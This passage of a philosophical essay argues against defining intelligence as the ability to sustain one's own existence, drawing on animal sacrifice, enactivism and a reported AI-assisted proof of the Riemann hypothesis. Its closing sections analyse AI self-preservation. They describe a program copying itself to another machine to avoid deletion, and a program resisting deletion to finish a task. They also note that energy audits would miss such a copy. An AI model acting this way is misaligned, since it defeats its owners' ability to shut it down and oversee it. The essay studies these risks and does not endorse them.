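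Smaller sacrifices fit the pattern too. Some long-tailed tits help to feed other birds' young, and Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, found that helpers were less likely to survive as a result. They also noted that few people had tested Hamilton's rule in cooperatively breeding vertebrates. In its most general form the rule covers all natural selection, even when *r* is zero, and biologists disagree about how much this abstract version explains. Either way, selection can favour a behaviour that shortens the life of the animal performing it.

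Spawning is the last thing a salmon does, which is a problem for the claim that survival is the goal organisms have by nature. Bruiger writes that the final goal of life "is its own continuance", which could mean that life goes on or that a particular living thing does. Spawning achieves only the first. If natural selection shaped what organisms try to do, it shaped them to survive when surviving helped them or their relatives to reproduce. A defender of the definition can still measure how well a salmon keeps itself alive, since self-maintenance doesn't depend on evolutionary history. But it is harder to say that this measures how well the salmon does what it is built to do.

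### People who put something else first

In 1982, after an airliner crashed into the icy Potomac River in Washington, a passenger named Arland Williams repeatedly passed a helicopter's rescue line to other survivors. He drowned before the helicopter could come back for him. Hamilton's rule doesn't explain this directly, because the others weren't his relatives. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* discusses an even harder case for the theory, in which an act harms the helper more than it benefits everyone else combined. Ordinary kinship can't explain such an act, because relatedness (*r*) between relatives is at most 1.

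People also accept the risk of death for a cause. During the siege of Leningrad in the Second World War, botanists guarded a collection of seeds, including rice, against cold, rats and hungry people. Several starved to death rather than eat it. They were desperately hungry but had decided that the seeds mattered more. Bruiger writes that however devoted a slave is to his master, "the goal of a human slave is to live". But many enslaved people risked their lives to escape or revolt, so staying alive can't have been their only goal.

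Much of mathematics has nothing to do with staying alive. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years proving Fermat's last theorem, a claim about whole numbers that had been open for more than three centuries. His salary would also have kept him fed if he had chosen an easier problem. Bruiger suggests that people can imagine an agent with arbitrary goals probably because a person can take on tasks that aren't the organism's own. This plausibly explains where the rival definition came from, but it also implies that some of what people do intelligently is outside his own definition.

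Suppose two sailors are below deck when their ship starts to flood. One works out that closing a valve will save the twenty people in the next compartment, that the valve closes only from her side, and that she has four minutes. She closes it in time and drowns. The other panics, runs the wrong way twice and falls through an open hatch to safety. It would be very odd to call his decisions more intelligent than hers.

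The survival definition can still count the first sailor as intelligent, because it defines intelligence as an ability, and she could probably have escaped more easily than the second sailor if she had tried. This is a good reply, but it credits her for an escape she didn't attempt and ignores the rescue she planned and carried out. A third sailor might be just as good at escaping, but close the wrong valve during the same rescue and drown without saving anyone. The survival definition would rate the first and third sailors as equally intelligent, even though the first planned the rescue well and the third botched it. A definition based on achieving goals can distinguish between them.

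The reply also works less well for the bee. She could flee, but her finely graded response to the alarm scent is useful only for deciding when to attack. A defender could consistently say that stinging is a good adaptation but not an intelligent one. But Bruiger counts reflexes as intelligent, so it would be strange if a reflex to hide from a badger qualified and an equally sophisticated reflex to drive it away didn't.

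### Counting parent and offspring as one

One way to keep the definition is to widen the self that a decision has to sustain. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological organization and cross-generation functions*, propose something like this to solve a problem about biological functions. On their theory, a part has a function if it helps to maintain an organization that maintains the part. Pumping blood is a function of the heart because it helps to maintain the body, which maintains the heart. Semen doesn't fit this theory, because the father's body produces it but it contributes to the existence of a different body.

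They answer that parent and offspring together form one self-maintaining organization. An organism replaces its matter and changes a great deal as it grows. They argue that its stages are one system because each passes its organization on to the next through a material connection. Parents also pass on their organization, and part of their body becomes part of the offspring. Looking at the individual or at parent and offspring together is a matter of "zooming". If this also applied to intelligence, a salmon that spawned would be sustaining itself, since its young would be a later stage of the same system.

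Artiga and Martínez, in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, object that this larger system is just a lineage. A donkey's semen would then have its function because earlier semen helped the donkey's ancestors to reproduce, which is what theories based on evolutionary history already hold. They also point out that no particular drop of semen helps to maintain itself. To find something that does, the organizational account would have to treat all the semen in the lineage as a single thing, which they call "outlandish".

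Mossio and Saborido (2016), in *Functions, organization and etiology*, reply that every biological loop requires a similar step. The heart keeps the lungs going, and the lungs later keep the heart going. This is a loop only if we ignore the passage of time and treat the earlier and later heart as the same. Mossio and Saborido also do this across generations. The system they have in mind is a pattern of interdependent parts in which "there are neither reproducers nor reproduced systems".

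Neither view helps the survival definition much. If Artiga and Martínez are right, widening the self brings back the appeal to evolutionary history that the self-maintenance account was meant to avoid. If Mossio and Saborido are right, the system that lasts is not the individual salmon that dies, so the salmon's death needn't be a loss to that system. This may be fine for a theory of functions, but "one's own existence" would no longer mean the individual animal's life, as it does when an antelope runs from a lion.

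The scale at which one defines the self also has to change from case to case. The dying bee has no offspring, so the self would have to be the colony. Sun and colleagues note that biologists often compare a colony to a single organism, with workers as its cells. On that view the colony makes a good decision when a worker stings, but it is unclear whether the worker has any intelligence of her own. For Arland Williams, the self would have to include strangers on the same plane. Saborido and colleagues say that the right scale depends on what one wants to explain, which is reasonable for functions. But if one chooses the self after seeing who died, the verdict depends on the observer, which is also the problem with Roachford's answer about the war hero. Enlarging the self doesn't account for Wiles's proof either, unless the proof helped his family or species survive.

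### Sustaining a way of life

Enactivists can also say that living bodies aren't the only things that sustain themselves. Di Paolo, Buhrmann and Barandiaran (2017), in *Sensorimotor Life*, extend the enactive approach from life to perception and action. A habit, for example, depends on its own exercise, a little as a cell's reactions depend on the membrane they help to rebuild. Someone who plays the violin every day finds it easier to play and is more likely to do so again, but the skill fades if she stops. Many habits also support one another, and together they make up a way of life that a person may work hard to keep. Di Paolo and Buhrmann (2017), in *The sense of agency*, hold that acts belong to a person because they "adaptively assert the constitution of the agent".

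The definition handles mathematics much better if sustaining one's existence includes keeping up the skills and interests that make one who one is. A mathematician who works on a proof does this, even if the proof does nothing for her body. This broader reading also explains why people can care about things that have no connection with food or safety.

Sacrifice is harder to explain in this way, because people's habits end when they die. The botanists who starved rather than eat the seeds didn't sustain their way of life, even if they stayed true to it and eating the seeds would also have ended it.

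Habits can also sustain themselves at a person's expense. A heavy smoker may be very good at making sure he never runs out of cigarettes. If intelligence is the ability to sustain one's habits, this skill counts in his favour, and a clever plan to quit counts against him. A defender could answer that the plan sustains his other habits, which he needs to be alive to keep. The defender would then have to decide how much each habit matters, and how to treat a person who sensibly abandons a whole way of life, such as someone leaving a cult. Ashby could tell a live horse from a dead one by measuring a few variables, but there is no comparable test for whether a way of life still exists.

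### Where intelligence came from

A more modest reply is that intelligence evolved because it helped animals survive, whatever people now do with it. Deery makes this claim and a stronger one in *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines*. He holds that a species' survival needs "most fundamentally shape" its intelligence, and that its intelligence should be measured by them.

The claim that survival shaped intelligence is very plausible, though Hamilton's rule implies that survival mattered only so far as it helped animals or their relatives to reproduce. The abilities Wiles used presumably go back to ancestors who had to find food, avoid predators and get on with each other. The botanists' loyalty to each other may have the same history. On this view, none of the human cases is a counterexample, because an ability that evolved for one purpose can be useful for others.

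But the claim about measuring doesn't follow from the claim about origins. Two of the bones in the human middle ear evolved from bones that formed the jaw joint in the distant ancestors of mammals, but that doesn't make chewing a measure of hearing. In the same way, survival could explain why intelligent animals exist without being the standard for how intelligent they are. A defender who makes only the claim about origins can accept that the first sailor's plan was intelligent, but needs some other definition to say why.

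## Whether a machine with nothing at stake can be intelligent

People may be able to prove theorems only because their ancestors had to reason well to survive. An AI system has no such ancestors. It also has no *stake*, meaning it has nothing of its own to lose, above all its existence, if its proof is wrong. Under the survival definition, such a system isn't intelligent, however good its answers are, because its decisions don't keep it in existence.

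Under this definition, the thermostat in the mountain hut has, on a generous reading, a little intelligence because it stops its own electronics from freezing, while a program that proves hard theorems has none. A survival theorist who finds this odd ranking embarrassing needs a reason to deny that either machine is really intelligent.

### Derived intelligence

Bruiger's reason is that a tool has only the "derived intelligence" of whoever designs or uses it. His argument goes roughly like this:

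1. A system has intelligence of its own only if it acts for purposes of its own.
2. It has purposes of its own only if it must keep producing itself and depends on its surroundings to do so, because otherwise nothing that happens matters to it.
3. Today's AI systems don't produce themselves. People build them and run them for human purposes.
4. Therefore, the intelligence they show belongs to the people who design or use them.

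Bruiger thinks that to satisfy the second premise, a robot would have to not only have a body but also need things from the world, as an organism does. He adds that an organism's cells, like the organism itself, maintain and reorganize themselves, whereas even a self-repairing machine might be made of parts that can't.

The premises show at most that an AI system's abilities don't serve the system. It doesn't follow that the abilities belong to someone else. People bred and trained sheepdogs to herd, and herding serves the shepherd, but the skill is still the dog's, and many shepherds couldn't do it themselves. Bruiger could answer that a dog has needs of its own, but those needs explain only its motivation to herd, not its skill.

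Bruiger also can't deny that a machine is intelligent just because somebody else made it. He counts an animal's reflexes as its own intelligence, although natural selection, not the animal, produced them.

### Jaeger's argument from agency

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, makes a different argument, which is mainly about *general* intelligence:

1. General intelligence includes the ability to set one's own goals.
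2. Only an agent, in the sense of something that acts on its own behalf, can do this.
3. Only a system that produces itself can be an agent.
4. Algorithms running on present-day computers don't produce themselves.
5. Therefore, they don't have general intelligence.

He supports the third premise with the example of a cell, whose first goal is to stay alive even though nobody told it to. An algorithm's goals always come from outside, even when the people who train it specify them very indirectly. A language model's goal, for instance, is to find patterns in a huge amount of text so it can complete phrases.

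Jaeger's argument depends mostly on its first premise, which he takes from a list of seven features of general intelligence: reasoning, solving problems, learning, using common sense, setting and adjusting goals, dealing with ambiguity, and finding new ways to represent what one knows. He thinks algorithms can manage only the first three. If setting one's own goals is part of the definition, and only living things can do it, no test of a machine's other abilities could show that it is generally intelligent. Someone who leaves goal-setting off the list can accept everything Jaeger says about cells and still call a machine generally intelligent.

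Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, describes the common view that to act is to act for reasons, which takes some understanding. On that view, a system needs intelligence to be an agent, whereas Jaeger holds that general intelligence requires agency. Wong also discusses the idea that a machine's agency is "parasitic" on human agency, and points out that the machine can still act even if this is true. Similarly, a machine whose intelligence is derived from humans could still be intelligent.

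### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns how closely a smooth formula predicts the number of primes below a given number. There are 78,498 primes below a million, for example, and the formula gives about 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, the error at a million can't be more than about 550, and a similar limit applies to every larger number.

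The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several separate checking programs had accepted the proof. Two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis rather than a similar-looking one.

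"Algorithmic mimicry", Jaeger's proposed new name for artificial intelligence, describes this result poorly. Output that only imitated the style of a proof would fail the checks, and there was no earlier proof to imitate. Unlike a simulated storm, which doesn't get anyone wet, a proof that passes these checks is real, whatever produced it.

Jaeger could give a better reply, that the Riemann hypothesis belongs to what he calls a *small world*, in which everything is explicit and every problem has a definite target. The hypothesis has an exact statement, and a computer can check the answer. He had already granted in 2023 that algorithms outperform people at many well-defined tasks of this kind, including intricate proofs with many steps. Organisms live in a *large world*, where information is scarce and often misleading. They first have to work out what the problem is, and even a bacterium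 has to tell food from poison.

This is a fair point about the target, but it seems less convincing about the search for a proof. Jaeger holds that an algorithm in a small world never has to work out what is relevant. But even if a proof is only 500 characters long and each character can be any of 100 symbols, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. That is far too many to try, so anything that finds the proof must pick out the few ideas worth pursuing. This looks a lot like working out what is relevant, even though the rules of the search are exact.

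We can infer much less from the proof about the rest of Jaeger's list. For example, mathematics doesn't test whether a system can handle an ambiguous request or use common sense in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### Whose intelligence found the proof

If a tool's intelligence is that of its designer or user, then someone at Anthropic had the intelligence to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The obvious candidate is Alpöge, who contributed a good deal. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his announcement at length. He says he had the two of them combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and guided them to the right place to apply those ideas. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

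Alpöge gives one example for mathematicians. An older argument proves a version of the hypothesis in a related setting, but it uses a device that is hard to find for whole numbers. He and Claude tried to replace the device with a chain of other constructions, and Claude suggested how long to make the chain. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to make his colleagues "fall out of their chairs".

Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so he isn't neutral about how much he and Claude each contributed. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on a mathematician's blog, Persiflage (2026) considers Alpöge unusually good at getting new theorems out of AI, but can't tell how much of this is skill and how much is access to better models and more computing power. Torres describes a case in which the user's skill can explain less. In October, OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, most of which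 came from a single prompt. If the user only asked the question, it's hard to see how the answer could mainly show the user's intelligence.

That leaves the designers. The engineers who built the first pocket calculators could have done any of the sums by hand, so we can naturally say that a calculator has its makers' knowledge of arithmetic. But nobody who trained Claude knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which is hostile to the enterprise, says that no human being can reasonably claim to be responsible for the proof "or even to understand" it. The association also denied that any mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct. The checks addressed that objection, but they didn't enable anyone to understand the argument.

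Bruiger could explain how a tool can exceed its makers by comparing Claude to a telescope, which lets astronomers see things that the telescope's makers never saw. But an astronomer has to interpret what the telescope shows, and Claude did much of the interpreting itself.

A survival theorist might credit the argument to the mathematicians whose work the model learned from. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. But Wiles also drew on decades of other people's work to prove Fermat's last theorem, and people still credit him with the proof.

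### The reply that people set the problems

Even if Claude did most of the work, a person had chosen the problem. Bruiger points out that solving problems is a different skill from finding the ones worth solving, and Thompson similarly remarks that living intelligence defines problems. The survival theorist can therefore say that the machine has only half of what people mean by intelligence and the missing half comes from having needs.

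The premise is true, but it also applies to people. Students work on problems their teachers set. Wiles didn't come up with Fermat's last theorem, but nobody concludes that his proof shows Fermat's intelligence.

AI systems can also depart from the problem they are given. Anthropic describes an earlier attempt by Claude to settle the Riemann hypothesis at someone's request. Claude failed, but it found a different result, offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two of the company's mathematicians then examined the work. Claude had at least recognized that this result was worthwhile even though its original attempt had failed. But the original request still came from a person, and recognizing a worthwhile result is very different from deciding what to spend one's life on.

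Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, treat the ability to find new problems as important without making survival the test of intelligence. They start from a definition they attribute to the psychologist William James, that intelligence is the ability to reach a fixed goal by variable means. They add that living things can also expand the range of problems they tackle and set new goals. They compare agents by how far the largest goal each can pursue extends in space and time, and they call this extent the agent's *cognitive light cone*. A bacterium's cone covers nearby sugar over the next few minutes, while a person's can include stabilizing food prices over the coming century.

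This measure would probably put today's AI systems below people in some respects, since people choose most of the systems' larger goals. But it doesn't support the survival definition, because some of the goals it ranks highest can't help to sustain whoever pursues them. The person who works on food prices for the next century, for example, won't be alive at the end of it.

### What the word would then mean

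A survival theorist can accept all of this and still deny that Claude is intelligent, since the definition only stipulates how to use a word. The theorist would then need another word, such as "competence", for what Claude has, and would have to admit that Wiles had it too while proving Fermat's Last Theorem.

The drawback is that most people who ask whether a machine is intelligent want to know about this competence. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test, including improving AI. He may be wrong, but finding out would require looking at how well AI systems solve new problems, and knowing that they have no metabolism wouldn't help much. By Carnap's standard of fruitfulness, a concept of intelligence that leaves out this kind of ability is at a serious disadvantage.

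Bruiger suggested that a system able to take on any goal, but with no goal of its own, "may prove to be a contradiction in terms", because that much flexibility might require an agent with its own interests. Claude isn't fully general, but people use the same model for mathematics, programming and conversation, and it doesn't have to keep itself alive to do any of them. So a machine with nothing at stake can apparently be much more flexible than Bruiger's suggestion would lead us to expect.

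### Giving a machine something to lose

One could argue that AI systems already have something at stake, because companies keep running the models that customers find useful. If someone scrambled a model's inputs, its answers would become worthless and its owner would soon withdraw it. By Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test, the model's information about its users might therefore count as helping it continue to exist.

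But it's unclear what would be lost if a company withdrew a model. Jaeger points out that an algorithm doesn't spend energy to persist. People can store it, erase it and load it again without affecting how well it works. A stored program differs from a bacterial spore, which is also nearly inactive, because the spore can die, while an exact copy of the program is as good as the original. Many copies of one model can also run at the same time, and the survival definition doesn't specify whether "one's own existence" refers to a single copy or to the model.

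Engineers can try to build in a need instead. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns which actions bring it the most reward, and the reward can depend on the state of the machine's own body. Suppose a delivery robot works best with its battery at 80%. Its "need" is the square of the difference between its charge percentage and 80, and its reward for charging is how much the need falls. The table shows its reward for adding 10 percentage points of charge.

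| Battery before charging | Need before | Need after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,500 | 1,600 | 900 |
| 60% | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| 70% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 80% | 0 | 100 | −100 |

The same amount of electricity is worth nine times as much to the robot when its battery is at 30% as when it is at 70%, and at 80% the robot is better off without it. If delivering a parcel earns 200 points, the robot will charge at 60% and deliver at 70% (ignoring the power that a delivery uses). This is a reasonable model of why an antelope stops grazing to look for water when it gets thirsty enough.

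It isn't obvious that the robot has anything to lose, though. An engineer could reverse the sign of the reward, and the robot would then try just as hard to drain its battery. The mutant bacterium that swims away from food shows that organisms can have reversed preferences too, but the bacterium starves, while the robot would only stop until somebody plugged it in.

An engineer could give a robot a real stake by storing everything it has learned in memory that is erased when the power fails. A flat battery would then destroy whatever made this robot different from any other. Its decisions about charging would sustain its existence in a fairly literal sense, so it would have some intelligence under the survival definition.

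Suppose a flat battery would destroy a robot, and someone secretly starts backing it up every night. The robot finds chargers as well as before and makes the same choices for the same reasons, but a flat battery no longer destroys it. Under the survival definition, the robot would lose most of its intelligence because of a file on another computer that it knows nothing about. So the robot's skill at finding chargers doesn't seem to depend on having something at stake.

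A defender could say that this robot still isn't enough like an organism. Jaeger thinks a machine would have to generate its own hardware according to its own goals, and he expects that if anyone ever creates general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory. Pezzulo and Levin are more optimistic about borrowing from biology. They want engineers to use parts that have some autonomy and keep rebuilding the system's abilities. One of their examples is a tadpole with an eye grafted onto its tail. The tadpole can use the eye to learn, even though it connects to the spinal cord instead of the brain. A robot that could recover from a change like this would be impressive for its flexibility, whether or not it could die.

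### Self-preservation and self-maintenance

A simulation is an easier way to give a program something to lose. Suppose a language model controls a character on a grid. The character starts with 20 units of energy, uses one at each step and gains five from each piece of food, and the simulation deletes the character when its energy reaches zero. If the character heads for food, avoids poison and refuses an order to cross a dangerous area, it appears to want to live.

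There are at least two other explanations. The model has learned from human writing, in which people nearly always try to stay alive, so it may be continuing the story in the usual way. An experimenter could test this by keeping the rules the same but calling the energy "points" and the deletion "the end of the round". If the character became much more willing to cross the dangerous area, most of its earlier caution came from the wording. The model may also be treating the situation as a game and choosing moves that score well. Chess programs protect their kings in the same way, and people don't take this as a sign that the programs fear death.

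Wong distinguishes two ways of studying agency. A researcher taking the *behavioural* approach, like a field biologist who meets a new species, asks whether its behaviour makes sense only if it is an agent. A researcher taking the *architectural* approach, like a physiologist, asks whether it has the right kind of internal organization. The character on the grid might pass a behavioural test, but it would fail the architectural test that Jaeger and Bruiger favour, because it does nothing to maintain the computer it runs on. When it moves to food, a number changes, but the processor would get its electricity either way.

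*Self-preservation*, meaning behaviour that tends to stop a system from being ended, is different from self-maintenance. If a program learns that its owner is about to delete it and copies itself to another machine, it has preserved itself, but people still supply the power and replace the broken parts.

The survival definition doesn't require self-production, so it would probably count a program as intelligent for copying itself to avoid deletion. A second program might be just as good at everything, including copying files, but let its owner delete it. The two are equally intelligent if intelligence is an ability, but the program that resists its owner is more intelligent if intelligence depends on what a system tends to do. The definition avoids this result only if it treats intelligence as an ability, but then a machine with nothing at stake could be very intelligent merely because it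 could protect itself if it had a reason to.

### Machines that compete with their makers

Bruiger thinks it would be a mistake to build a machine that met his standard. Such a machine would try to sustain its own existence, and its goals might conflict with those of its programmers. People who keep automating to extend their control could therefore lose it. He recommends powerful tools that stay under human control, and notes that a tool can be reliable enough without interests of its own. A self-driving car, for example, needs only a low enough error rate.

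Hossaini (2025) argues in *Modelling the Threat from AI* that AI could be dangerous without being highly intelligent. Evolution produced organisms that act for themselves long before it produced any that reason, and bacteria kill more people than "smart bombs" do. He describes a crude robot from 1998 whose small neural network learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects, partly because its limited vision and movement simplified the task. If a machine like that could also produce its own replacements, Hossaini thinks it could spread like zebra mussels and do widespread harm.

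Hossaini and Bruiger are worried about much the same kind of machine, but they describe it differently. Bruiger would call a robot intelligent if it were very good at finding energy and replacing itself. Hossaini would say that the robot has *agency*, the capacity to make independent, self-interested decisions, and he holds that intelligence alone doesn't motivate anything. His vocabulary is more useful for thinking about risk because it distinguishes a system that can prove theorems but has no interests from a stupid machine that looks after itself, and the two need different precautions.

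A system without biological agency may still be unsafe. Staying in operation is useful for most goals, so a program might resist deletion just to finish a job someone gave it. Bruiger asks whether tools that aren't agents could take over, but leaves the question open.

Hossaini wants engineering standards that limit machines' ability to take energy directly from their environment, and audits of the energy that digital systems use, to detect any that have begun to act for themselves. These measures might catch a robot that gathers its own energy, but they would probably miss a program that copied itself to another of its owner's computers and kept running there, because the owner would still be paying for the electricity.
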